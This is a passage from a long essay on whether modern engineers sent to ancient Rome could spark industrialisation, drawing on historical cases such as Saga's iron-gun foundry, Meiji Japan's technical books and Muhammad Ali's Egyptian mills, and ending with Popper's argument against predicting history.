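This is why Tabarrok emphasizes printing. If it let craftsmen afford copies of Vitruvius, the Roman writer on architecture and machines, they might start to improve their own tools and win more respect for doing so. Printing would then speed up every other invention. He thinks it needed no new materials and little new design, since Rome was full of wine and olive presses. He also thinks the lack of printing may have been the only thing holding Rome back, but he allows that the Romans might have taken centuries to think of printing.

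Ideas play a similar role in Helen Dale's novel *Kingdom of the Wicked*. In her story, according to Reaction, Archimedes survives the siege of Syracuse, and the inventions that follow have made the Mediterranean economy grow rapidly by the time of Tiberius.

### What each idea requires

The blog Isegoria calls inventions "time-traveler technologies" if a traveller could introduce them without first building dozens of others. Only some of the obvious candidates qualify.

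| Idea | What the traveller would have to make | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Positional numerals | Nothing | Pupils willing to give up the counting board |
| Hygiene based on germ theory | Soap and boiled water | Doctors who believe in living things too small to see |
| Wheelbarrow | A wheel, an axle and two shafts | Fairly smooth ground |
| Spinning wheel | A wheel, a cord and a spindle | Spinners with time to learn |
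| Printing | Type, ink, a press and paper | Readers who can pay |
| Precise engine cylinders | Large castings and a boring machine | Hard cutting tools and skilled founders |
| Cheap steel | A blast furnace, a converter and a powerful blower | Heat-resistant brick, ore and a great deal of fuel |
| Electric power | Generators and miles of insulated copper wire | An engine or large water wheel to turn the generators |

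A good workshop could manage the first five, but the last three each need products from industries Rome did not have. Even an idea that needs no manufacturing can spread slowly. Fibonacci explained Arabic numerals to Italian merchants in 1202, but many European bookkeepers still used Roman numerals in 1500. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in his Vienna maternity ward disinfect their hands. The death rate among mothers fell from about one in nine to about one in eighty, but many of his colleagues still rejected his explanation.

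The spinning wheel is the best candidate for an idea that Rome lacked. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) describes how it works. A cord runs from a large upright wheel to a small spindle, so that one turn of the wheel spins the spindle many times. The spinner draws a loose strand of fibre away from the spindle to thin it, lets the spindle twist it into thread, and winds the thread onto the spindle. Any Roman wheelwright could have built one, but the engineers would need to find someone to learn the hand movements and teach them to others.

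The spinning wheel was also cheap. English wheels before the Industrial Revolution were rarely worth more than a shilling, about two days of a spinner's earnings. Suppose a Roman wheel cost ten times as much, or twenty days' earnings, and only doubled a spinner's speed. A woman who did the equivalent of 100 full days of spinning a year would save fifty of them, so the wheel would pay for itself in about five months.

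Devereaux objects that Roman weavers worked too slowly to use the extra thread. But many of the women who spun at home also wove, and they could have spent the time they saved at the loom. The thread's quality is a more serious problem. When the spinning wheel reached Europe in the Middle Ages, some cloth guilds restricted its use because it made weaker thread than a hand spindle did.

The wheelbarrow is different because someone in the ancient world had already thought of it. An inventory of building equipment from Eleusis in Greece, carved in stone in the late fifth century BC, lists what seems to be a one-wheeled vehicle. The inventory is the only Greek source for the wheelbarrow, according to Book and Sword's *In Praise of Folly*, and no Roman evidence has turned up. Book and Sword suggests that labour was often so cheap that even a wheelbarrow was not worth buying, and that large building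 projects were partly a way to give poor people work.

The price explanation is doubtful. Diocletian's edict capped a carpenter's pay at 50 denarii a day, twice a farm labourer's. If a wheelbarrow took a carpenter four days to build, his work would cost as much as eight days of a labourer's. A barrow that let one man move as much as two men with baskets would recover that cost in eight working days. Perhaps Roman builders did not care about the saving, or they used wheelbarrows and no record survives. A traveller could find out which within a month by lending one to a contractor.

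### Inventions that came late

If the spinning wheel was feasible in Rome and nobody invented it for another thousand years, then a lack of ideas sometimes held technology back. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls such inventions "ideas behind their time", and in 2010 he gave randomised clinical trials as an example.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes work by Brian Potter, who used the AI model Claude to estimate how early people could have made a wide range of inventions. Most appeared soon after they became possible. For instance, an aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which did not exist until about 1880, so the Wright brothers were only about fifteen years late in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have, and canning and the Jacquard loom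 came fairly late. These dates depend on Claude's judgment of what was feasible, but Potter has published the prompts and answers so others can check them.

A traveller could choose the exceptions, inventions simple enough for Romans to make. The first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper. In the early nineteenth century, Nicolas Appert preserved food by sealing it in glass jars and boiling them, half a century before Louis Pasteur explained why this worked. A Roman glassblower could have made a suitable jar, and the army would have been an obvious customer.

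Several other late inventions look less mysterious on closer study. According to proposed explanations collected by The Roots of Progress, the wheel needed a smooth axle and perhaps metal tools to make it, and the threshing machine needed better manufacturing. The flying shuttle is harder to explain. The historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to it before 1733, although people had been weaving for thousands of years.

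Crawford (2022) agrees with Devereaux that an invention needs both a workable design and a market. Once both exist, how soon someone invents it depends on how many people have the time, money and motive to work on it, and how easily they hear about each other's work. He would expect this to take several decades in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries before then. He concludes that most late inventions need no special explanation. His argument also implies that a feasible and profitable idea could go unnoticed in Rome for centuries, and that a traveller could introduce it on arrival. On small inventions, Crawford is therefore closer to Maxwell Tabarrok than their dispute suggests.

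### Useful knowledge and the cost of labour

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offers a deeper reason to think that knowledge was scarce. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2003) divides useful knowledge into prescriptive knowledge, which is instructions for making or doing something, and propositional knowledge, which is beliefs about how nature works. A bread recipe is prescriptive, while the fact that yeast is alive is propositional. A baker who doesn't know that fact can still follow the recipe, but will find it harder to work out why a loaf failed or how to improve the next one.

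Mokyr writes that before 1750 people had "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". Medieval Europeans invented the mechanical clock, spectacles and movable type, but these added little to total output. Technology could not keep the economy growing because too few people understood why techniques worked.

If Mokyr is right, explanations may be the most valuable thing the engineers bring. A Roman doctor who understood germ theory, and had not just been taught to wash his hands, could work out that he should also boil his instruments and keep latrines away from wells.

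Mokyr also emphasises access costs, the time and money a person must spend to learn something that someone else knows. A smith in Gaul gains nothing from an engineer in Rome whom he never meets. Printing greatly reduced these costs, which is the best support for Tabarrok's proposal. But Mokyr thinks that what people printed and who could read it mattered just as much. A manual also would not give the smith the tacit knowledge he needed to follow it.

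William Benzon agrees with Tabarrok that Rome was short of ideas but disagrees about which ones. In *Why didn’t Rome have an industrial revolution?* (New Savanna, 2025), he argues that the Romans could not conceive of the universe as clockwork, and that Europeans learned to do so partly through decimal arithmetic. The Antikythera mechanism is a problem for this theory because its builder had modelled the heavens with gears.

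Allen argues that the idea for the spinning jenny was easy, and that the hard part was the years of work needed to make it useful. James Hargreaves was an illiterate weaver who used no new science. He needed about three years and probably less than £500, and someone had to believe that the result would be worth the expense.

Allen calculates what a spinning jenny was worth to a woman who spun at home. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings in England. If she worked 250 days a year at 40 per cent of full time, she did the equivalent of 100 full days. A jenny that tripled her output saved her 67 of those days, worth about 35 shillings. After 7 shillings a year for repairs, she gained 28 shillings a year. Over the machine's ten-year life, that was a return of 38 per cent a year. In France, where jennies cost more and spinners earned less, the return was 2.5 per cent. In India, by a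 rougher estimate, a spinner would have lost money.

The French had ample opportunity to copy the spinning jenny. John Holker, an English exile who worked for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire to get one in 1771, and officials promoted it. Yet France had only about 900 jennies by 1790, nearly all in state-aided workshops, while Britain had about 20,000 in 1788.

Some economic historians doubt that English wages were as high as Allen believes. Pseudoerasmus' *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* (2016) expresses great admiration for Allen's work but scepticism about this theory, and a passage quoted by Decoherency (2017) cites Judy Stephenson's research as a reason to think the evidence for high wages is weaker than it seemed. But even if English spinners earned a quarter less than Allen assumes, the return on a jenny would be about 24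 per cent, still well above the 15 per cent that he thinks they could have got from other investments.

The same formula can be applied to Rome. At a required return of 15 per cent, a jenny is worth buying if it costs less than about 220 days of a spinner's earnings. It cost about 134 days' earnings in England and 311 in France. Nobody knows the Roman figure, so a traveller who built a working jenny might find no buyers. A spinning wheel would be well under the limit, whether it cost a few days' earnings or a few weeks'. Allen's argument therefore counts much more against expensive machines than against the cheap ideas that Tabarrok's case depends on.

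### Printing in Rome

Printing would take more work to set up than a spinning wheel. The traveller would have to cut each letter into hard metal, punch it into copper to make a mould, and cast many copies in a lead alloy. They would also need an oily ink that sticks to metal. The Romans had the main metals and already stamped names on bricks and lead pipes. But one of Tabarrok's readers noticed that Crawford's list leaves out paper, and argued that printing would be pointless on parchment or papyrus because both were too expensive. A parchment copy of Gutenberg's Bible took the skins of about 170 calves.

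The engineers could probably make paper themselves. Papermakers beat rags to a pulp, spread it on a sieve and dry the sheets. Roman mills that drove hammers for crushing ore could have beaten the rags. The Chinese court official Cai Lun is said to have presented his improved method to the emperor in 105 AD, five years after the engineers reach Rome. The need for paper might delay the first printed book by a few years.

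Diocletian's price edict suggests how much printing could save. It capped a scribe's pay at 20 denarii for a hundred lines of second-quality writing. Vitruvius's work on architecture would fill roughly 10,000 lines, so copying it would cost about 2,000 denarii, or eighty days of a farm labourer's wages, not including the papyrus. Book prices in Europe fell by about two thirds in the fifty years after Gutenberg. A similar fall in Rome would cut the cost of the book to about 27 days' wages, which a workshop owner could afford but his workers could not.

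The owners may have had the money. Peter Temin estimated that income per person in Roman Italy was comparable to the Dutch Republic's in 1600, as Mark Koyama notes in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

Literacy is a bigger obstacle to Tabarrok's plan. A common estimate is that around one Roman in ten could read. In an empire of 60 million, that is enough readers to keep printers in business, but Tabarrok's plan depends on manual workers being able to read. Allen argues that literacy spread in Britain because trade made reading useful and high wages let parents pay for schooling, so literacy was partly a result of prosperity. His example of Hargreaves is also a problem for Tabarrok, because Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was illiterate and could not have read even a cheap copy of Vitruvius.

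History also counts against the claim that printing alone would have been enough. About 260 years passed between Gutenberg's press and Newcomen's engine. The Chinese printed with carved wooden blocks for centuries before Gutenberg, and the Koreans had movable metal type before him, but neither country industrialised as a result. Mokyr notes that even Elizabeth Eisenstein, the historian best known for arguing that printing transformed Europe, conceded that the effect of early technical books on science and technology is "open to question".

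The engineers might do better than Gutenberg because they would have better books to print. Nearly two hundred of those 260 years passed before Evangelista Torricelli showed in the 1640s that air has weight. Newcomen's engine relied on that principle and followed within seventy years. The engineers could explain the principle in a pamphlet. But over the same period, Britain also acquired the cannon foundries and deep coal mines on which Devereaux's account depends, and Rome could not have gotten either from a pamphlet. Because the ideas and the complements developed together in Europe, we can't tell from its history how long either would have taken without the other.

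### Whether demand can follow an idea

In a review of Allen's work, The Roots of Progress contrasts Mokyr's emphasis on the supply of innovation with Allen's emphasis on the demand for it. The dispute about Rome is about whether supply can create demand. Tabarrok's argument requires that cheap books make people want to read, and that readers become inventors. Devereaux and Allen think the buyers, and much of the skill, must already exist.

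The steam engine offers evidence for both sides. In the early eighteenth century, it burned 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. By the middle of the nineteenth, it needed only 2, which made engines worth buying in countries where fuel was expensive. So building and using a crude machine can develop the skills to improve it and create demand for it. But this happened in Britain, where enough people could already afford to run the crude version.

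A French project of the 1780s came close to testing the twenty-engineer scenario. The government sponsored an ironworks in Burgundy with four coke-burning furnaces, like the best British ones. It had suitable raw materials, plenty of capital and experienced English engineers, but it failed commercially because coal cost too much in France, which the engineers' skill could not change. Japan also hired foreign engineers a century later, with far more success.

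## What happened when industrial knowledge reached societies without industry

We can't test what twenty engineers would do in ancient Rome, but in the nineteenth century books, machines and experts from industrial countries reached places that had no industry. People in Japan and Egypt started with less than the ironworks in Burgundy had and tried to do more. Their records show fairly well what they had and lacked.

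### Saga builds a furnace from a book

The Saga domain in south-western Japan helped guard the port of Nagasaki against foreign ships. Around 1850 its ruler, Nabeshima Naomasa, decided to put new gun batteries on islands outside the harbour. His foundries could not supply enough bronze guns, so he wanted iron ones, but no Japanese furnace could melt enough iron at once. European foundries used a reverberatory furnace, in which the fuel burns in one chamber and a tall chimney draws the hot gas over the metal in another.

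Saga worked from a Dutch book from 1826 in which Ulrich Huguenin described how the royal foundry at Liège cast iron guns. It had no foreign instructor and no furnace to copy. According to Saga City's *杉谷雍助と築地反射炉* (2005), a short biography, the technical chief was Sugitani Yosuke, a scholar of Dutch who had helped translate the book. His team included metal casters and swordsmiths.

They finished the first furnace in four months. The Saga City Board of Education's *幕末佐賀藩の鋳鉄関連施設* (2010), a guide to the excavated site, summarises Sugitani's log of the first sixteen castings, the first four of which failed completely.

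| Casting | Iron loaded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 kg | Half melted, but only about 30 kg ran out |
| 2 | 1,200 kg | Half ran out, no gun |
| 3 and 4 | Not given | No gun |
| 5 | 900 kg | First gun, with a fifth of the iron spoiled |
| 7 | 1,800 kg | All the iron melted |
| 14 | 1,800 kg | Iron flowed well enough to satisfy Sugitani |
| 15 | 7,200 kg in four furnaces | First 36-pounder |

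Huguenin had warned that iron turns as thick as syrup when the furnace is not hot enough. After the second casting, Sugitani saw that this was the problem, but the next two castings still failed. An ironworker from Iwami, the province that supplied the iron, told the team that he had been through many such failures.

Huguenin had also written for founders in Liège, so the team had to find Japanese materials by trial. Their first moulding sand was poor, so they replaced it with one that local potters used, and they made their furnace bricks from potters' clay. To bore the solid castings, they built a machine from Dutch drawings. European foundries powered theirs with steam, according to Saga Museum's *Model of boring machine of cannons*, while Saga used a waterwheel. At first the drill advanced about 30 centimetres in 24 hours, and in the dry season the wheel stopped for months.

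The team learned most by bursting their own guns with heavy charges and examining the broken metal. The gun from the sixth casting burst with 3.4 kilograms of powder, the one from the seventh with 3.75, and the twelfth with 4.1. The eighth gun burst with much less, partly because the workers had bored it by hand and the hole was off-centre. After the fourteenth casting, about a year and a half after the first, Sugitani wrote that his iron was not yet as good as Western iron but not far behind it.

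He was a little optimistic. When the shogun's government asked for 200 guns in 1853, Saga agreed to make only 50 because it doubted it could cast them reliably. Its engineers questioned the Dutch in Nagasaki the following year, so they did eventually have teachers. In 1857 two of their guns burst in a battery near Edo, and Saga blamed the Iwami iron. The guns were also an old design. Saga City notes that interest in the furnaces faded once the government let domains buy foreign weapons.

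Every Japanese furnace of this type was built from the same book, but not all of them worked. The Hagi domain spent heavily on its furnace and then closed it. MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, attributes Hagi's failure to its charcoal and pig iron, and Saga's success partly to coal from its own mines. But according to Sugitani's log, Saga used charcoal, and when it tried coal in 1854 the results were poor. Saga's complete translation of the Dutch designs, which MLIT also mentions, and its skilled craftsmen are better explanations.

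Saga is good evidence that people can make difficult machinery from written instructions. But the people there could buy pig iron, the crude cast iron that their furnace melted, and the Romans had none. The engineers in Rome would have to build a blast furnace before they could start on the problems Sugitani faced.

### Copying a laser from published papers

A study of laboratories seems to conflict with Saga's success. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British physicists trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser from a Canadian defence laboratory. The design was public, and the physicists were experts with modern equipment. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that none of them built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or a new member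 of staff. Contact with someone who knew the literature but had never built the laser did not help.

The missing information could be very simple. In one of Collins's later examples, the wire between two parts of the laser's circuit had to be short. A circuit diagram does not show the length of a wire, so a physicist could follow it exactly and get no light. People who had a working laser might not mention the wire's length, because they had never tried a long one. Collins (2001) described a measurement on sapphire crystals that a Moscow group had reported around 1980. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat it until 1999, after physicists from Moscow and Glasgow had worked together.

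Saga's team did without this kind of help for four years. This may be partly because Huguenin wrote a manual for founders, while the physicists had short papers meant to announce a result. The physicists could also telephone a colleague after a few failures, so Collins could not observe how many more attempts they would have needed on their own. Sugitani had nobody to call, but his ruler kept paying for the work. Perhaps persistent people can rediscover tacit knowledge for themselves, as Saga's team did over fourteen castings.

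An older Japanese case shows how much a single visitor can add. In 1543 Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima with matchlock guns, and the island's lord bought two. According to a chronicle written about sixty years later, a local swordsmith copied the barrel but could not work out how to make the screw that closed its end. A smith who came with the Portuguese the next year showed him. Japanese workshops were soon making guns in large numbers, and within a few decades the guns had changed how Japanese armies fought. This is probably the closest real case to what optimists expect in Rome, because the smiths could already do nearly all of the work and warlords wanted to buy the guns.

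The engineers in Rome would have an advantage over Saga, since they could stand beside the smith and correct him. But they would have tacit knowledge only of their own jobs, and an engineer who has designed turbines for twenty years may never have poured molten iron.

### Meiji Japan

After 1868 the new Meiji government tried to acquire both written and tacit knowledge for the whole country. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) tests whether the written knowledge made a difference.

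In library catalogues for 33 languages, 84 per cent of the technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. Japanese readers had few more, and translators needed new words because Japanese had none for much of what the books described. Officials and government translators used Chinese characters to coin terms such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. The government's dictionaries of 1862 and 1871 helped to standardise these terms. Between 1880 and 1890, the number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 to 2,823.

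The lack of a dictionary delayed one early cotton mill. The lord of Satsuma had an English book on spinning, but his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could read Dutch and not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year, and the mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

To measure how much the new books helped, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had most to learn from Britain. They collected 460 English technical manuals, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century, and summaries of all British patents from 1780 to 1852. They then measured how similar the wording of each industry's manuals was to the wording of the patents:

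relevance of industry *i* = (P · Mᵢ) / (|P| |Mᵢ|)

P lists how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, with less weight for those that appear everywhere. Mᵢ is the same list for the industry's manuals. The result is 1 if the patents and manuals use terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. The measure doesn't depend on what the Japanese chose to translate, so it can't be high just because officials favoured industries that were already doing well.

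The researchers compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, using trade records for 93 industries in 37 countries and colonies. In Japan, an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster. Over ten years, exports growing by 5 per cent a year would rise by about 60 per cent, while exports growing by 17 per cent a year would rise almost fivefold. The higher-scoring industry's productivity, which the researchers estimated from the same trade data, grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster.

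Japan was unusual. In places where people spoke none of the four main technical languages, the industries with the most to learn from British patents increased their exports more slowly than others. The researchers report a positive effect in places where people spoke one of the four, but only relative to the other places. Their coefficients add up to an effect of less than one percentage point a year where people spoke one of these languages, which is close to zero. Perhaps these countries had already learned most of what they could from the old patents.

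The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's exports grew more slowly in the industries with high scores. This pattern reversed around 1890, and the reversal was clear by 1895, soon after the technical books appeared. Manufactured goods rose from about a quarter of Japan's exports in 1883 to about 60 per cent from 1896. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and carried out most of its reforms by 1875, so the researchers doubt that the opening or the reforms explain such a sudden change.

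Other things changed in the 1880s, however. Children who had entered the new compulsory schools in the 1870s were reaching working age. In 1883 the Osaka Spinning Company opened Japan's first large, profitable cotton mill, which other firms copied. Its engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had trained in a Lancashire mill. Textiles had the highest relevance scores, so his training, rather than the books, could account for some of the pattern, though Juhász and colleagues get similar results when they leave textiles out. Relevance explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in growth among Japanese industries.

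The Japanese government hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers rather than relying on books. Together they worked a total of 9,506 years. A Japanese purchasing agent had recommended buying "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, with each dead one. The foreigners alone cost about 2 per cent of the national budget in 1876. A land tax of 1873 paid for much of this, and by 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China did.

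China's supply of technical books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per person in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and fast growth began only after 1976. The researchers blame Mao's policies for the slow growth and regard technical books as necessary but not sufficient for industry.

### Muhammad Ali's factories in Egypt

Egypt had machines and experts a generation before Japan did. Its ruler Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer who took power in 1805, wanted an army that did not depend on foreign suppliers. He built cotton mills, an iron foundry and a naval arsenal, brought in European technicians, and sent students to France. By 1834, according to Lost Futures' *Egypt's Forgotten Industrial Revolution*, about thirty mills had 400,000 spindles and were exporting yarn and cloth around the Mediterranean.

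Batou (1991), in *L'Égypte de Muhammad-'Ali*, argues that historians have generally underestimated Egypt's achievement under Muhammad 'Ali. By his count, Egypt had about the fifth-highest number of cotton spindles per person in the world. The historian Roger Owen doubted that "industrialization" was the right word for factories with so little powered machinery.

The first mills, in the late 1810s, used European machines. These broke down within a few years, and the Egyptians could neither repair them nor find reliable foreigners who could. Muhammad Ali then had local carpenters and smiths build simpler machines under French supervision. This solved part of the problem, since a craftsman who has built a spinning jenny can usually mend it. The foundry still had to import its iron and coal.

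Egypt had no coal, little wood and no fast streams. A ton of coal that cost 12.4 francs in Newcastle sold for 75 to 100 francs in the interior of the Nile Delta. Muhammad Ali sent expeditions to look for coal and planted over a million acacia trees for charcoal. Most mills ran on oxen, eight to a wheel in four-hour shifts. The oxen slowed down when tired and sped up when goaded, and the uneven motion broke the machinery.

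By a rough estimate, coal for a steam engine in the Delta cost about as much as hiring workers to supply the same power, before anyone paid for the engine and a mechanic. Lost Futures argues that muscle was cheaper, because an engine burned £6 of coal in a twelve-hour day while 400 workers cost only £4, but the engine and the workers did different amounts of work. At Delta prices, £6 bought about 1.5 to 2 tons of coal. If the engine burned ten pounds an hour for each horsepower, roughly what Watt's engines needed, that was enough to supply 28 to 38 horsepower for the whole day. The same £6 would have hired 600 workers. If each trod a wheel for eight of the twelve hours at a tenth of a horsepower, together they would have averaged about 40 horsepower over the day.

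At Diocletian's prices, by contrast, hired men cost at least three times as much as firewood for a Newcomen engine. A Roman mine near woodland would therefore have been a better place for a steam engine than Muhammad Ali's Egypt, even though Egypt's engines were far more efficient than Newcomen's.

A reader of the essay doubted that energy was the mills' main problem. The mills lost money, but the reader guessed that fuel was not even their second-largest cost, and suggested repair skills, the quality of the workers and the price of capital instead. There is evidence for some of these. Officials took workers from their villages by force and tattooed them to stop them escaping. An English visitor estimated that the mills wasted half of their raw cotton. Panza and Williamson (2013), in *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?*, distrust such visitors because British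 travellers made similar complaints about American factories in the 1830s. They add that using a lot of labour and cotton made sense where both were cheap.

The mills closed in stages. In 1833 Muhammad Ali sent most of the workers to war, cutting the workforce from about 30,000 to 6,000. Owners and tenants abandoned fifteen of the thirty mills between 1837 and 1840, during a European depression. An Anglo-Ottoman treaty of 1838 banned state monopolies and limited import duties to 3 per cent. Egypt did not apply the treaty until it lost a war a few years later, when it also had to shrink the army that bought much of the cloth. Cattle plague killed the oxen. By 1849 two cotton mills were left.

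British pressure therefore came after the decline had begun, though it made recovery harder. World prices at the time were pushing poor countries out of manufacturing and into exporting crops. Panza and Williamson find that Muhammad Ali's subsidies and import barriers held back this shift, and they judge the policies a success in that narrower sense. They do not claim that the policies transformed the economy or were worth their cost.

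His grandson Ismail tried again after 1863, with cheaper and more efficient engines. In 1864 Egypt bought about a fifth of all the steam engines Britain exported. Within about a decade, more than a thousand steam pumps were working in the Delta, but most kinds of factory still lost money because coal was expensive. Egyptians used steam engines mainly for irrigation and for cleaning cotton.

### European explorers who starved

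In Egypt, machines failed because the country lacked the fuel and mechanics they needed. People's knowledge can fail in the same way when they move to a new place. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), describes European explorers who died in places where local people had lived for generations.

In 1846 ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition near King William Island. His 129 men had several years of food, a large library and the best equipment in the British navy, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit raised children on the same island. They knew how to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, what to make a harpoon from, and how to burn seal fat to keep warm and melt ice for drinking water. Henrich argues that no group of clever people could have worked all this out in the time the sailors had. When Roald Amundsen wintered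 there half a century later, he learned from the Netsilik and survived.

This case is less clear than it looks, because the Netsilik hunted in small bands, and over a hundred men in one place might have starved even with Netsilik skills.

In Henrich's Australian example, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in 1861. The local Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers later gathered and ground it themselves. They ate several pounds a day but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it with a lot of water, among other steps, and their method removed much of the danger. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was alive when a rescue party arrived.

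The explorers had copied the part of the method that they could see was useful. Nobody knew about vitamins in 1861, but the Yandruwandha had a recipe that worked without that knowledge.

The engineers in Rome would not starve, because they could buy bread, but they would be more likely to make this mistake at work. An engineer learns rules for steel of a known grade and fuel of a known quality, neither of which a Roman smith sells. The smith may have habits that look like superstition but keep his iron from cracking. Saga's founders and potters knew the local materials, while Franklin's officers had nobody with them who knew how to live on the island.

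### How fast technologies and incomes have caught up

Individual cases may be unusual, so it helps to look at many countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Nobody recorded most of these first uses, so Comin and Hobijn inferred their dates from the curve of later use, such as the tonnage of steamships each year.

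The average lag was 45 years, but it was much shorter for newer technologies. In later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, the average falls from about 120 years for steamships to about 7 for the internet. This difference is mostly real. Leaving out countries that have not yet adopted a technology can make its average lag look shorter, but nearly every country now has the internet.

Comin and Mestieri also found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use those technologies has widened. The date of a country's first telephone is a poor guide to when most people there can make a call. Egypt under Muhammad Ali had steam engines early by world standards, but only a handful.

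Growth in output per person shows how quickly a country as a whole can change. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output per person grew by about 0.5 per cent a year from 1801 to 1831. The rates below for Meiji Japan come from Juhász and colleagues, and those for post-war Japan and South Korea are rounded from the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. China's comes from official statistics, which some economists consider too high.

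| Economy | Growth per person per year | Years to double | Growth if it lasted 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1801–31 | 0.5% | 139 | 1.3 times |
| Japan, 1870–85 | 0.6% | 116 | 1.3 times |
| Japan, 1885–1900 | 1.4% | 50 | 2 times |
| South Korea, 1960–90 | 7% | 10 | 29 times |
| Japan, 1950–73 | 8% | 9 | 47 times |
| China, 1978–2018 | 8.4% | 9 | 56 times |

The fastest of these economies doubled in about one-fifteenth of the time Britain had taken. This is catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy adopts methods that others have already developed. It shows that most of the time Britain took was not physically necessary. The British had to invent the machines, find out which were profitable, and train the first people to run them, and later countries could skip much of that work.

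Japan in 1950 and South Korea in 1960 already had railways, power stations and schools. They could buy machine tools from abroad and pay for them by selling goods to richer countries. Meiji Japan could also import whatever it could afford, but it started from a position more like Rome's and grew much more slowly. In its first fifteen years of reform, its economy grew hardly faster than Britain's.

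### What the engineers could expect

These cases contradict the strongest claims on both sides. Devereaux thinks the Romans could not have built a Newcomen engine without first developing other technologies, but in Saga, good craftsmen with a manual acquired an unfamiliar technology within two years. Egypt spun cotton on a large scale for two decades with almost no coal. But its industry collapsed even though it had the ideas, the machines and foreign teachers. Mao's China had far more technical books than Tabarrok imagines for Rome, and its experience counts against his hope that cheap books might have been enough.

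In the successful cases, the smiths of Tanegashima and the foundrymen of Saga could already do nearly all of the work, and someone with money wanted the product. These conditions favour simple inventions like the spinning wheel, and also weapons, since rulers will pay for guns even when each one costs too much. They count against steam engines in most of the Roman Empire, except possibly in the silver mines.

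Unlike any of these places, Rome would have no industrial country to turn to for help. Saga's engineers could question Dutch sailors, Japanese mills could order British machines, and even Egypt could import coal at a price. If a part broke in Rome, no factory anywhere could send another. However, Roman industry would also have no industrial rivals. Egyptian mills had to compete with Lancashire and later lost their protection under a treaty, while a Roman workshop with a poor spinning machine would only have to do better than women using drop spindles.

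The surviving record probably makes the engineers' chances look better than they were. Historians have studied Saga's foundry and Meiji Japan closely because they succeeded, while the Hagi furnace is less famous. If a shipwrecked sailor once described a useful machine to villagers who ignored him, probably no one wrote it down. The study of Japanese exports is less affected by this problem because it also covers countries that did not industrialise.

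Meiji Japan also gives an idea of how much teaching it takes to industrialize. If twenty engineers all survived and worked for fifty years, they could give Rome 1,000 person-years of instruction. The Japanese government bought nine and a half times as much for a country with little more than half the Roman Empire's population, and most of its pupils could already read.

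## Whether the next steps of a technology can be foreseen

The twenty engineers would reach Rome already knowing that steam engines work and that railways come later. People who try to foresee a new technology lack such knowledge, and some writers doubt that they can ever get enough of it to be useful. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the strongest claim, in 1957, that logic alone makes it impossible to predict the course of history.

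### Popper's argument

Popper made the claim in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The book attacks the belief, which he associated with Marxism above all, that history follows laws we can use to predict it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
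3. Therefore, we cannot predict the course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper defended the second by arguing that if we could predict what people will know tomorrow, we would already know it today, so it would not be new tomorrow. Someone in 1700 who foresaw Watt's separate condenser in enough detail to describe it would thereby have invented it, 65 years before Watt.

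Mises Wire objects that this is true only by definition, and compares Popper with a professor who tells his class they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper similarly defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. It follows that we don't have it, but not that there will be much of it or that we can't correctly guess what scientists will come to accept. The essay agrees that the future will probably bring a great deal of unexpected knowledge, but bases this expectation on past experience rather than logic.

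Forecasters also reply that we can know something about a discovery without knowing its content. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

Rates of improvement can sometimes be foreseen. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. He predicted ten more doublings by 1975, from about 60 components to about 65,000. Moore did not know how engineers would fit them all in, but the densest chips that year came fairly close.

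Physical limits are another. By the 1850s physicists knew that no heat engine can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T₁ / T₂

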